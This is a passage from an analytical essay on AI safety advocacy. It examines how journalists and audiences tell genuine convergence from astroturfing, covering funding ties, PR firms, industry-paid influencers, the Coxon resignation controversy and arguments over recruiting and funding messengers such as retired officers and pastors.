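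There is little public evidence on AI. The clearest known case of AI safety funding supporting work with military figures is the survey in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that helped create the AI course for churches and mosques, ran the survey, and the Future of Life Institute supported both projects. Between April and July 2026, the survey collected answers from 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical experts, 87% of whom had worked for the US government.

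The respondents were worried about losing control of AI. 87% put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 10% or higher, and the median estimate was 33%. Among those who answered both relevant questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. But they were more worried about misuse by adversaries, which 72% ranked among the top three threats from advanced AI, compared with 39% for humans gradually handing over decisions to AI.

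Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, co-signed the foreword with the think tank's chief executive. He had far more experience of the subject than a general who had only attended a two-day briefing. In the foreword, the two call the results "not comforting" but do not call for a halt. Their main demand is for much better testing of AI systems, inside and outside government.

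The foreword also claims that the organisers chose a sample of over 100 to avoid bias in either direction. A larger sample can't prevent bias if the people who agree to take part are unusual. More than 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they were well informed but not typical of retired officers. The survey still has an advantage over a single recruited general, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the spread of answers as well as the average. The middle half of the estimates for loss of control ran from 15% to 75%.

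The Institute for Security and Technology named its funder, the Future of Life Institute, in the first sentence of its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). That information can easily drop out of news coverage. DiMolfetta (2026) covered the survey for a government technology site in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*. Neither the headline nor the summary mentioned the funder, though the summary did say that nearly half the respondents had served in the Defense Department. Someone who only skimmed the page would have seen the result simply as a warning from officials.

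Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He is probably the most senior officer to have endorsed a safety group's position. Who approached him or Shanahan is not publicly documented.

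Other military warnings about AI concern different dangers. Robert Dees, a retired Army major general, wants the United States to control the technology it relies on in an arms race (Dees 2026, *A retired general's warning*). His concern is which country or company controls AI, and it could justify building AI faster. Retired officers also signed a letter defending Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*, but that dispute was about the government's treatment of an American company. A campaigner who counted all these people as worried about losing control of AI would be exaggerating.

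No safety group has a well-documented programme that pays or trains retired officers to warn about loss of control, though unpublicised programmes may exist. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine, worked at Humans First more as a political organiser than as a military expert.

The older cases can help a safety group decide how to treat retired officers, but they don't show whether a retired general would persuade anyone that AI might escape human control. A group that wants to fly twelve retired officers to Washington to meet senators, for example, should tell them in writing, before they accept, who is paying, including any donor behind an intermediary. It should ask about their board seats and consulting work, and tell the senators about both the funding and these ties. It should also promise to keep inviting officers who criticise it in public, since McCaffrey's treatment gave the other analysts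 a reason to stay quiet. Some officers will decline when they hear the donor's name, and the group will have to find others or send fewer.

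## How journalists, opponents and audiences tell convergence from astroturfing

Barstow had internal Pentagon documents, and McGlinchey had three former Marines willing to describe their trip. Most people who suspect astroturfing have no such evidence, so they rely on public information, such as a donor that several groups share, to try to work out whether the speakers reached their views independently.

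The likelihood ratio, used earlier to weigh endorsements, can also weigh these cues. It shows why a cue can be true and easy to document but nearly worthless as evidence of astroturfing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of arranged campaigns about AI risk have Coefficient Giving's money somewhere behind them, and that 70% of independent groups do too, because one foundation supplies so much of the field's money. Finding that money then multiplies the odds that a campaign was arranged by only about 1.3. If one arranged campaign in ten publishes the same odd sentence under a dozen names, and only one independent movement in a thousand does so by chance, finding the sentence multiplies the odds by 100.

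| Cue | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared donor | Several groups depend on the same money | Whether the donor shaped their views or picked groups that already held them |
| Staff who move between groups | The people know each other and could have coordinated | Whether they did, since specialists in a small field often change jobs within it |
| Common public relations firm | Somebody arranged publicity | Who wrote the message, and whether the firm arrived before or after it |
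| Repeated wording | The texts have a common source | Whether anyone paid the speakers or they copied each other |
| Timing | The speakers reacted to the same event or followed the same plan | Which of the two it was |
| Incorporation papers | Who created an organisation, and when | Who controls it now |
| Fundraising platform or tracking link | Which company handles the sign-ups or clicks | Who that company's client is |

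Incorporation papers showed who had founded Humans First, but not whether its founders still had any say in running it. Reporters have used similar records to investigate industry groups. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* began with Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry group Build American AI and an organisation called the Digital First Project, and went on to American Resolve, a nonprofit that the political consultancy Targeted Victory set up. American Resolve appears to send most of its money back to the consultancy. Such payments are better evidence that a founder still has control than incorporation papers are.

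### Politico and the Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of fellows, technology specialists who work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) became a model for later exposés of AI safety funding. The fellows advise officials and do not campaign in public, but the article applied to them most of the cues that critics now use on campaigners.

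It started with the donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The foundation had also given more than $15 million that spring to RAND, a large research organisation, and $97 million since 2019 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Experts from both had testified to Congress about long-term risks. So the foundation was paying for some of the advice senators heard and some of the staff who helped them assess it.

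The article also described the network's personal ties to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's four-member board. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of the trust that helps govern Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president and had once shared a home with its chief executive. Critics told Politico that the network was promoting licences for advanced AI that would protect the leading companies from competitors.

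These ties gave people an opportunity and perhaps a motive, but they didn't reliably show what Anthropic wanted. Jack Clark, one of its founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". Sam Altman of OpenAI had supported it, and OpenAI had its own links to the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Anyone who claimed that the network served its friends' companies therefore had to explain why those companies' leaders disagreed about licensing.

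In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members, and asked recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final. That is plausible, but congressional staff could already use the draft as they would a finished proposal.

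The other document, which Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, concerned how Horizon chose its fellows. It said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but it also promised ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. By the time of the article, the sentence about shared interests was missing from Horizon's page on the fellowship. This suggests that the programme at least began with a preference for sympathetic applicants. Such a preference weakens an adviser's endorsement even if nobody later tells the adviser what to say.

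Politico had much less evidence of what the fellows changed. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on a law about computer chips. The article cites no bill with a passage that a fellow wrote against a senator's wishes, so the phrase "took over Washington" goes well beyond the reporting. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a narrower complaint that holds up better. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", and Horizon's director had declined to say how much of its current budget came from Open Philanthropy.

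### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

People used the same kinds of evidence again in September 2026, in a much angrier argument. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. His posts had 173 million views within about two weeks. An AI company employee who resigns to warn about AI is an unexpected messenger, and critics immediately asked who was behind him.

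Crozier (2026) made the shared-donor charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the Washington Examiner on 17 September. The article's central factual claim is that people allied with Anthropic back organisations that publish warnings about AI. The quotation marks around "independent" in the headline imply that these organisations are not independent.

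The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to cover AI in newsrooms, shows what that kind of evidence can establish. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in donations since 2022, of which 89% came from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, so "Anthropic allies" is a fair description of the donors if it means investors in the company.

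Mentioning the shared donor would mislead readers if they took it to mean that Anthropic chooses the stories. To show that it does, a reporter would need evidence such as an editor's email passing on a donor's request. A reporter could also compare how Tarbell's fellows and other reporters at the same newspapers write about Anthropic. If the fellows were less critical, the shared donor would matter more.

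Bass (2026) made the strongest version of this argument in a post on X. He noted that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into a foundation, and estimated that their value there had risen from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He argued that this foundation is the main funder of both the Tarbell Center and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's chief executive had proposed METR as an outside evaluator. Bass concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" and cannot assess the company independently.

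Part of this is a reasonable worry. Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that he would put any return from Anthropic back into his philanthropy, so organisations that depend on him may well have more money to ask for if the shares rise. But a financial interest in a company's success is different from a salary from the company. Bass's conclusion also requires that alarming people about AI makes Anthropic more valuable. Alarm might do that by leading to rules that hold back competitors, but it might also lead to rules that stop Anthropic from training its next model. We can't infer which effect is larger from the existence of a shared donor.

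Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) relied more on careers. It described some AI safety experts as "regulatory migrants" from efforts to counter disinformation, including one who had been a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, and pointed out that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. A conservative reader may care about these backgrounds because they help predict an expert's politics, but they don't show that the experts coordinated. Someone who once studied online propaganda might have moved to AI because grants were available or because the subject interested them.

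Coxon had said he was not working with any third-party organisation, but Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety figures, was booking his interviews. One source also said that before Coxon's announcement, the firm had booked Nate Soares, a well-known campaigner, for interviews that overlapped with it.

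How much the firm's involvement matters depends on when it began. Hiring a firm on 9 September would be unremarkable, because someone whose posts reach a hundred million people in a day will get more calls than he can answer, though Coxon should then have stopped saying he had no such help. If the firm was involved on 7 September, somebody planned the publicity and his denial was false. The claim about Soares suggests planning, but it rests on a single anonymous source. Neither date would show that anyone else wrote Coxon's warning.

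In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher, accepted that Coxon's fears seemed "heartfelt". But he argued that Coxon had belonged to the effective-altruism movement before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the movement's network helped him choose when to speak out. If Coxon held these views years ago, nobody needed to supply them, and it is more likely that he would have spoken without a sponsor. It would also mean that he was never an ordinary programmer who became alarmed by his own work, so audiences who were impressed by that story should be less impressed.

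The warning's rapid spread is weak evidence of a plan, because there is a good explanation that doesn't involve one. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon with people who had resigned earlier. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and there was no public anger at data centres to help spread his message. By 2026 that anger was widespread. The newsletter Obsolete added that if money could buy 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image. That is a good argument against the claim that the audience was fake, but it doesn't address Pirate Wires' complaint about who arranged the interviews.

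### A count of the critics

Tyler Johnston then examined Coxon's critics in much the same way. He runs the Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit that publishes the investigative site Model Republic, so he has as much of a stake in the dispute as the critics do. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. All nine became much more common immediately after the resignation.

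He found that much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups that the AI industry supports, including Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He concluded that the accusation of running a concerted campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

Johnston's method doesn't fully support that conclusion. Johnston searched for accounts making these attacks and then looked at who owned them. This can show that industry figures took part, but it can't reliably estimate how much of the whole backlash they produced, because the search would miss ordinary users who made the same complaint in unusual words. The jump after 8 September is also what one would expect if people had read Coxon's posts and disagreed. Posts supporting Coxon presumably jumped on the same day, and his critics would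 have described that increase as coordinated.

Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI and deserve scepticism, and that several of the busiest critics have no known industry ties. A few of these critics are on the left and dismiss the warnings as hype that helps the AI companies.

Many of the others posted under their own names. A venture capitalist who attacks AI regulation from an account with his firm's name on it is lobbying in public, so his readers can discount what he says. The same goes for the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported an organised effort by people around the president to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". This supports Johnston's suspicion that some of the backlash had organisers, but an organised campaign is astroturfing only if its sponsor is hidden.

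### Paid influencers and invented critics

Some of the industry's supporters did hide their identities. Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported when the offshoot launched that it is a nonprofit and does not have to name its donors.

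In 2026 SM4, a marketing agency working for Build American AI, offered money to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics. Her report for WIRED in May, which Obsolete quotes at length, described offers such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. An SM4 staff member said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) stressed that the influencers were "left-of-center" and did not disclose the payments. The group campaigns against large technology companies, so its wording calls for some caution, but the main evidence is an offer Lorenz received herself, which does not depend on inferences from donors or timing.

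These were unexpected messengers too. A progressive influencer who worries about Chinese AI sounds more independent than a venture capitalist who does. If viewers couldn't tell that the industry was paying, this was astroturfing by any of the usual definitions, whatever the influencers believed. The same rule applies to safety groups that pay creators. When ControlAI sponsored Hank Green's channel, viewers could see who the sponsor was.

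Responsibility for the campaign is less clear. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had not funded them. Its president, Greg Brockman, had given Leading the Future $25 million, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had helped set the group up, though he said he was no longer involved in running it. Obsolete also reports that Leamer, Build American AI's director, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text to a Transformer reporter, which OpenAI denied. The documented link is closer than the one between Anthropic and the Tarbell Center, because a serving executive helped create the organisation, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI approved the TikTok videos.

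Build American AI also says it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* estimated from Google and Meta's advertising records that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on sign-up advertisements, or roughly a dollar a name. Some of the advertisements told viewers that "Congress must act now", which someone worried about AI might easily have read as a call for regulation. The people on the list appear to be real, but Transformer could not tell how many support the group's aims. Transformer added that the other side also uses spin. Public First Action calls its work a fight against "Big Tech", though Anthropic was the only donor it had disclosed at that point.

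Other episodes involved invented people. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received questions from a reporter called "Michael Chen". Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that Calvin passed the email to Johnston, whose detection software indicated that a machine had written it, along with nearly everything else on the reporter's site. Such software sometimes misjudges a single email but is unlikely to be wrong about almost a hundred articles. Leading the Future said that an outside contractor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract. The Saudi embassy had also blamed subcontractors, and outsiders can't easily check either explanation.

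Lorenz and Johnston then linked Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them. It posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" and boasted about sabotaging data centres. If the link is right, the second account is astroturfing in reverse, with a sponsor inventing an extremist to discredit a movement it opposes.

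The link between the accounts and the super PAC requires care. The headline of The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says the super PAC is funding calls for violence, but the text ties the accounts "to people connected to" the super PAC. A contractor's employee posting for their own amusement would fit the description in the text but not the one in the headline.

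The most thorough tracing so far concerns Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for each click or sign-up they bring in. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found at least two dozen AI campaigns, in which more than 80 influencers had "likely" received money to promote articles. Most of the posts did not mention payment. Philip Dowdell, who wrote the report, followed the links:

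- An influencer posts a shortened link to an article.
- The link passes through an address called mycreator.studio, which records a code for the influencer and the campaign.
- The reader lands on the article, often with "urban_legend" in the web address as the source of the visit.

WIRED had reported in 2022 that Urban Legend used another address, and links through that address had also passed through mycreator.studio. An old version of Urban Legend's terms promised payment for results the company tracked. This is much stronger evidence than a shared donor or a suspicious date, because an influencer posting spontaneously would have no reason to use somebody else's tracking code. It isn't conclusive, since a fan who copied a link from an influencer's post would also copy the code.

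The links are stronger evidence of Urban Legend's involvement than of who its clients were. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, who had accused Humans First of being astroturf. That doesn't make his accusation wrong, and he may not have known how his work was being promoted. Three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI, so Urban Legend's influencers were not all working for one side. Urban Legend declined to comment.

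Repeated wording is less conclusive. In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found their posts suspiciously similar. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* called it a "reasonable guess" that Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers, was responsible, because several of the accounts appeared to have taken part in its earlier campaigns. The posts probably had a common source, but it would take more evidence to show that the influencers were paid, and more again to identify a client.

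A company can benefit from a covert campaign without having paid for it. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* reports that accounts promoting the chipmaker Nvidia belonged to a network it traced to an Israeli influence operation. Nvidia benefited, but that doesn't establish that it was the customer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reports banning accounts, probably from China, that covertly joined arguments about American AI. OpenAI has an interest in associating its critics with China. Even if it is right about every account, that doesn't show that an American pastor who makes a similar argument is part of a Chinese operation.

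### Two declarations and one organiser

Joint statements are harder to classify than fake accounts, because the signatories are real people who openly disagree about almost everything else. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Hinton, Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

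Several of the signatories already had a record of concern about AI. Hinton had been warning about it since he left Google more than two years earlier, and Bannon had for years given Joe Allen airtime to attack transhumanism, so neither man got his fears from an organiser. The signature of Mike Mullen, the retired admiral, needs more explaining, since his reputation rests on commanding forces and not on AI. The signatories also understood the statement in different ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described it as a requirement that companies show their systems are safe first, rather than a ban in the usual sense.

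*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out the following March, after the New Orleans meeting that the Institute's Max Tegmark had invited Allen to. Its endorsers include 42 organisations, among them the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Ben Cumming, the Institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was "the only issue" on which Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing.

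The history of some endorsers supports him. In September 2023 Public Citizen, the consumer group that Nader founded, helped convene a congressional briefing on how existing AI harms civil rights. Politico described it as part of an effort to build a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network. Two and a half years later Public Citizen endorsed the same declaration as ControlAI and Pause AI, which are mainly worried about extinction. A group that had worked against the safety movement's priorities is unlikely to be controlled by it.

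Other endorsements are less independent. The Congress of Christian Leaders is Johnnie Moore's organisation, and the Institute had already helped to publicise his letter to Trump. Moore had told the president that he did not want AI slowed down, yet his group appears beside one called Pause AI. The two groups really do disagree, but few people would object to headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies".

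An organiser can search for wording as a recruiter searches for speakers. Moore won't sign a draft that calls for a halt to AI development, and Pause AI won't sign one that praises innovation, but someone who keeps revising will eventually find a sentence that both accept. The signatures then show that the groups can agree on a sentence, but not that unions and evangelicals were each moving towards that position on their own. As The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

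The authorship of both texts is poorly documented. That matters more than it would for an ordinary petition, because the organisers offer the variety of the signatories as evidence. The Pro-Human declaration's list of endorsers shows the Future of Life Institute as one logo among 42, which understates its role in bringing people together. The fairest description of the group behind each statement is an open coalition with a dominant organiser. If the Institute published the drafts and a record of who asked for which changes, outsiders could see how much each group contributed and what it refused to accept.

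### What ordinary audiences notice

Most people never look up a grant or follow a link. Conservative writers had been calling Humans First astroturf for four months before the July data centre protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, but few of the marchers who spoke to Transformer knew much about the group.

The example suggests that the charge of astroturfing had reached political insiders but not the people Humans First was accused of deceiving. It also suggests why exposure might eventually matter, since the progressives who emailed the local organiser about the national group evidently cared who was behind it. But a few interviews among some thirty marchers can't represent the country, and people who turn up in the rain to oppose a building may care less than most about who else is there.

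No pollster appears to have published a survey asking Americans whether they have heard the claim that effective altruists, or AI companies, are behind the warnings about AI, so the closest evidence is indirect. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling in which AI rose more in public importance in one week that September than in the whole previous year. At the end of the month, after nearly three weeks of articles about doomers and propaganda, 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The charge may have persuaded some people, but most Republicans still held the view it was meant to discredit. The poll doesn't show how many of them had heard the charge.

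Even attentive voters would have struggled to tell who sponsored that autumn's election advertisements. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future had sent $20 million each to Think Big, which addresses Democrats, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans. Think Big praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised a Texas candidate as a "MAGA warrior".

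Public First Action, which had received $40 million from Anthropic, did much the same. It gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democratic candidates and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC for Republican ones. The advertisements Koltai describes don't mention AI. Baeza Garcia reported that Public First Action had used its own name when it announced its $15 million project to persuade conservatives. A Texan who saw an advertisement from Defending Our Values would have had to read federal filings to learn that Public First Action had paid for it and was also helping a Democrat in Texas.

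Readers who rely on reporters to do the checking also need to ask who pays the reporters. Much of the best work on industry influence comes from Transformer and Model Republic, which have ties to the safety movement, and much of the work on the movement comes from outlets that oppose it. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported in October that another nonprofit close to the movement would fund coverage of AI. Readers can deal with this by giving more weight to reports that publish their documents, as Dowdell did with his links, because a hostile reader can check those.

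### When opponents make the charge anyway

Some campaigners reply that this care isn't worth the trouble, because opponents will call any warning astroturf. There is good evidence that they are right about the opponents. Strom (2026) used the word "propaganda" in *What's Behind the Current Anti-AI Propaganda Campaign?* on 11 September, three days after Coxon resigned and nearly two weeks before Pirate Wires published its claim about DEY. His accusation did not depend on the involvement of a public relations firm.

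An accusation that critics would make in every case is not evidence in any particular case. If a columnist would call a pastor a puppet whether or not the pastor was recruited, the likelihood ratio is 1, and readers who know the columnist should not change their minds because of the accusation. Documents that the columnist attaches can still give them reason to. Disclosure therefore helps even against a determined opponent, because it leaves the opponent with only the accusation.

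Opponents may also have to retreat to a weaker claim when a messenger's views have a documented history. Schachtel conceded that Bannon and Beck might be sincere, and argued instead that others had "harvested" their views. Goertzel gave up the idea that Coxon was pretending and turned to arguing about publicity. Both weaker claims may be true, but saying that a man had help publicizing his sincere belief does much less damage than saying he was paid to express it.

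A messenger's record has to cover the claim in dispute, so a pastor's old sermons about lonely teenagers won't help him defend a new one about extinction. It also helps if the messenger has said something inconvenient to the group he is accused of speaking for. Allen's doubts about extinction made it hard to present him as the Center for AI Safety's mouthpiece, and a statement from the Center could not have had that effect.

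Joseph Hutchinson could give a reporter the names of people in Orangeburg who had asked him about AI before he preached on it. A hostile columnist might ignore them, but a reporter from the local paper probably wouldn't, and neither would the 150 people in his church, some of whom had asked him themselves.

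## The arguments for and against recruiting, training and funding messengers

Since opponents will call some honest messengers puppets anyway, a safety group might conclude that it has nothing to lose by recruiting freely. The case against cultivation holds that it has a good deal to lose. It rests on four premises:

1. Unexpected messengers are valuable because they seem independent.
2. Cultivation makes them less independent.
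3. The tie between messenger and sponsor will probably come out.
4. Exposure costs more than the messenger gained.

If all four are true, a group that cultivates a pastor or a general is paying to ruin what it wanted from him.

### Does a messenger have to seem independent?

A messenger who only translates an argument or draws attention to it is useful even if nobody thinks he is independent.

Independence matters more when the audience is politicians. In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues that 99 senators struck down the ban on state AI laws because they believed the opposition to it was genuine. Some campaigners have told him that public support matters in elections no matter who stirred it up. Leicht replies that when politicians see 5,000 activists, they want to know whether many more people feel the same way, and are not after the activists'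 own votes. If a safety group recruited and placed those activists, they are poor evidence of what anyone else thinks.

The premise therefore holds when a messenger is supposed to be evidence that a warning is true or that many voters share it, but not when his job is to explain.

### How recruiting, training and funding affect independence

The claim that cultivation makes messengers less independent is too broad, because recruiting, training and funding work differently.

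Recruiting a messenger makes his agreement weaker evidence for listeners, because the group chose him for agreeing, as the likelihood calculation showed. It doesn't change his beliefs or his income. Recruiting can even be a sign that the group has given up control. In *The Flood*, an essay from mid-2026, Leicht writes that good political operatives may be open to persuasion on substance but "cannot be controlled on the tactics". Joe Allen, who walked out of Humans First, fits that description. Recruiting is acceptable if the group tells people how it searched and how many refused.

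Training is harder to judge. Preparing a pastor for hostile interviews changes little about what he thinks, but teaching him what to fear about AI may change a lot, even if nobody gives him a script. One boot camp for online creators told its fellows that they did not have to post about AI. The reporter Celia Ford found that the message that AI will kill everyone spread among them anyway, down to the wording of their protest posters. A pastor can return a grant more easily than he can undo the influence of several weeks with people who all share one fear. Groups that teach the subject should therefore include people who think the danger is exaggerated.

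Funding gives the sponsor the most leverage, because a sponsor can stop paying. *Encounter*, a magazine that the CIA and the British Foreign Office secretly financed from 1953, shows how a sponsor can have influence without dictating content. Declassified UK quotes the historian Frances Stonor Saunders, who wrote that its editors could publish anything that "did not adversely affect American interests". An editor whose own opinions stayed within that limit might never have noticed it. But money is also the easiest kind of support to disclose, because a grant has a date, an amount and a payer, unlike the influence of a friendly training course.

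### Will the tie come out?

The CIA also partly funded the National Student Association, an American student organisation, for about fifteen years before the public found out. A campaign that needs to win one vote next spring might accept that risk of exposure.

The secret came out because people talked. In March 1966 the Association's president, Philip Sherburne, told it to the development director, Michael Wood. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Spying on Students*, Wood told his best friend in strict confidence, and that friend told his own best friend, also in strict confidence. Wood's story eventually reached the magazine *Ramparts*, whose reporters confirmed it by tracing the money to foundations that a declassified history in the National Archives describes as having "no visible means of support".

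AI safety groups are less able to keep secrets than the CIA. Their largest donors publish many of their grants, their staff move between organisations, and their opponents have lawyers. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* describes OpenAI's efforts to make critical groups reveal their funders. The company suspected that one group had ties to Elon Musk because the group's chair lived in a house belonging to a firm called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the firm after the street, which used to be Tesla Street. An opponent who looks that hard will wrongly suspect some ties, but will probably find the real ones too.

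This premise still holds for hidden ties, although they may not be exposed until long after the vote. It does not apply to a tie the messenger has already announced.

### Does exposure cost more than the messenger gained?

Messengers and outlets can survive the exposure of their secret backing. Frank Kermode and Stephen Spender resigned from *Encounter* when the CIA's role became public, but the magazine lasted until 1991, according to Prospect's *The mystery behind “Encounter” magazine* (2022). Gloria Steinem, who had knowingly taken part in the CIA's student work, later said "I'd do it again". In the front-group experiment, an argument kept some of its effect after its sponsor lost credibility.

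But exposure also hurt people outside the original programme. *The All-Purpose Rich Uncle* (Kempton, 1967) compared the student scandal to a spy story in which unmasking one agent leads to unmasking all the others. Leicht expects something similar in AI policy. He writes that senior Trump administration officials readily dismiss advice they can link to the main AI safety donors. He thinks that once recruitment efforts become public, these officials will also dismiss people whom nobody recruited.

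The charge can also last a long time. One round of the Evangelical Immigration Table's 2013 radio advertisements, which critics linked to George Soros, cost $400,000 and used local pastors in 56 congressional districts, according to Christianity Today's *Radio Ads Continue ‘Largest Ever’ Immigration Reform Effort by Evangelicals* (2013). When the Southern Baptists' public policy arm left the Table in 2025, the conservative Western Journal ran the headline *Southern Baptist Entity Finally Announces Split from Soros-Backed Group*. The politics of immigration had changed so much by then that the Baptists might have left anyway.

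A group that cares about a single vote may well gain more from a hidden messenger than it loses when he is found out. The premise is much stronger if the group also counts the losses to other pastors and charities, who had no say in taking the risk. The four premises together make a good case against hidden cultivation, but they show only that open cultivation makes a messenger less valuable than he would have been unprompted.

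### The case for cultivating messengers

Supporters point out that every successful movement has had organisers. In a 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence, a member of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, writes that movements "don't emerge in a vacuum" and that protests against particular uses of AI have not yet joined up. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* urges campaigners to go to churches, unions and town halls and talk to people there as equals. However, the first of Social Change Lab's five ingredients for a movement is anger, which a grant can't provide. The history of organising supports helping people who are already worried about AI much more than it supports recruiting a general who has never thought about AI to be the face of a campaign.

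A better argument is that many willing speakers lack money and knowledge. A pastor with 150 people in his church can't spend a month writing a course for other clergy. Alfour (2026), who designed ControlAI's plan for approaching lawmakers directly, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policymakers and members of the public have never heard of the risk of extinction. He thinks safety organisations wrongly assume that their main problem is persuasion. If he is right, a two-hour briefing would provide most of the help these speakers need and a salary would add little, so their lack of knowledge is mainly a reason to offer briefings, which also create the least dependence.

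Opponents also pay messengers. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In August its offshoot Build American AI had roughly $50 million and was about to start a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026)). Some of the industry's recruitment has been covert. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI* reports that the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child safety groups to support a bill without mentioning OpenAI, its biggest funder. Futurism's *Open Secrets* reports that organisers at several of these groups said they were blindsided when they found out.

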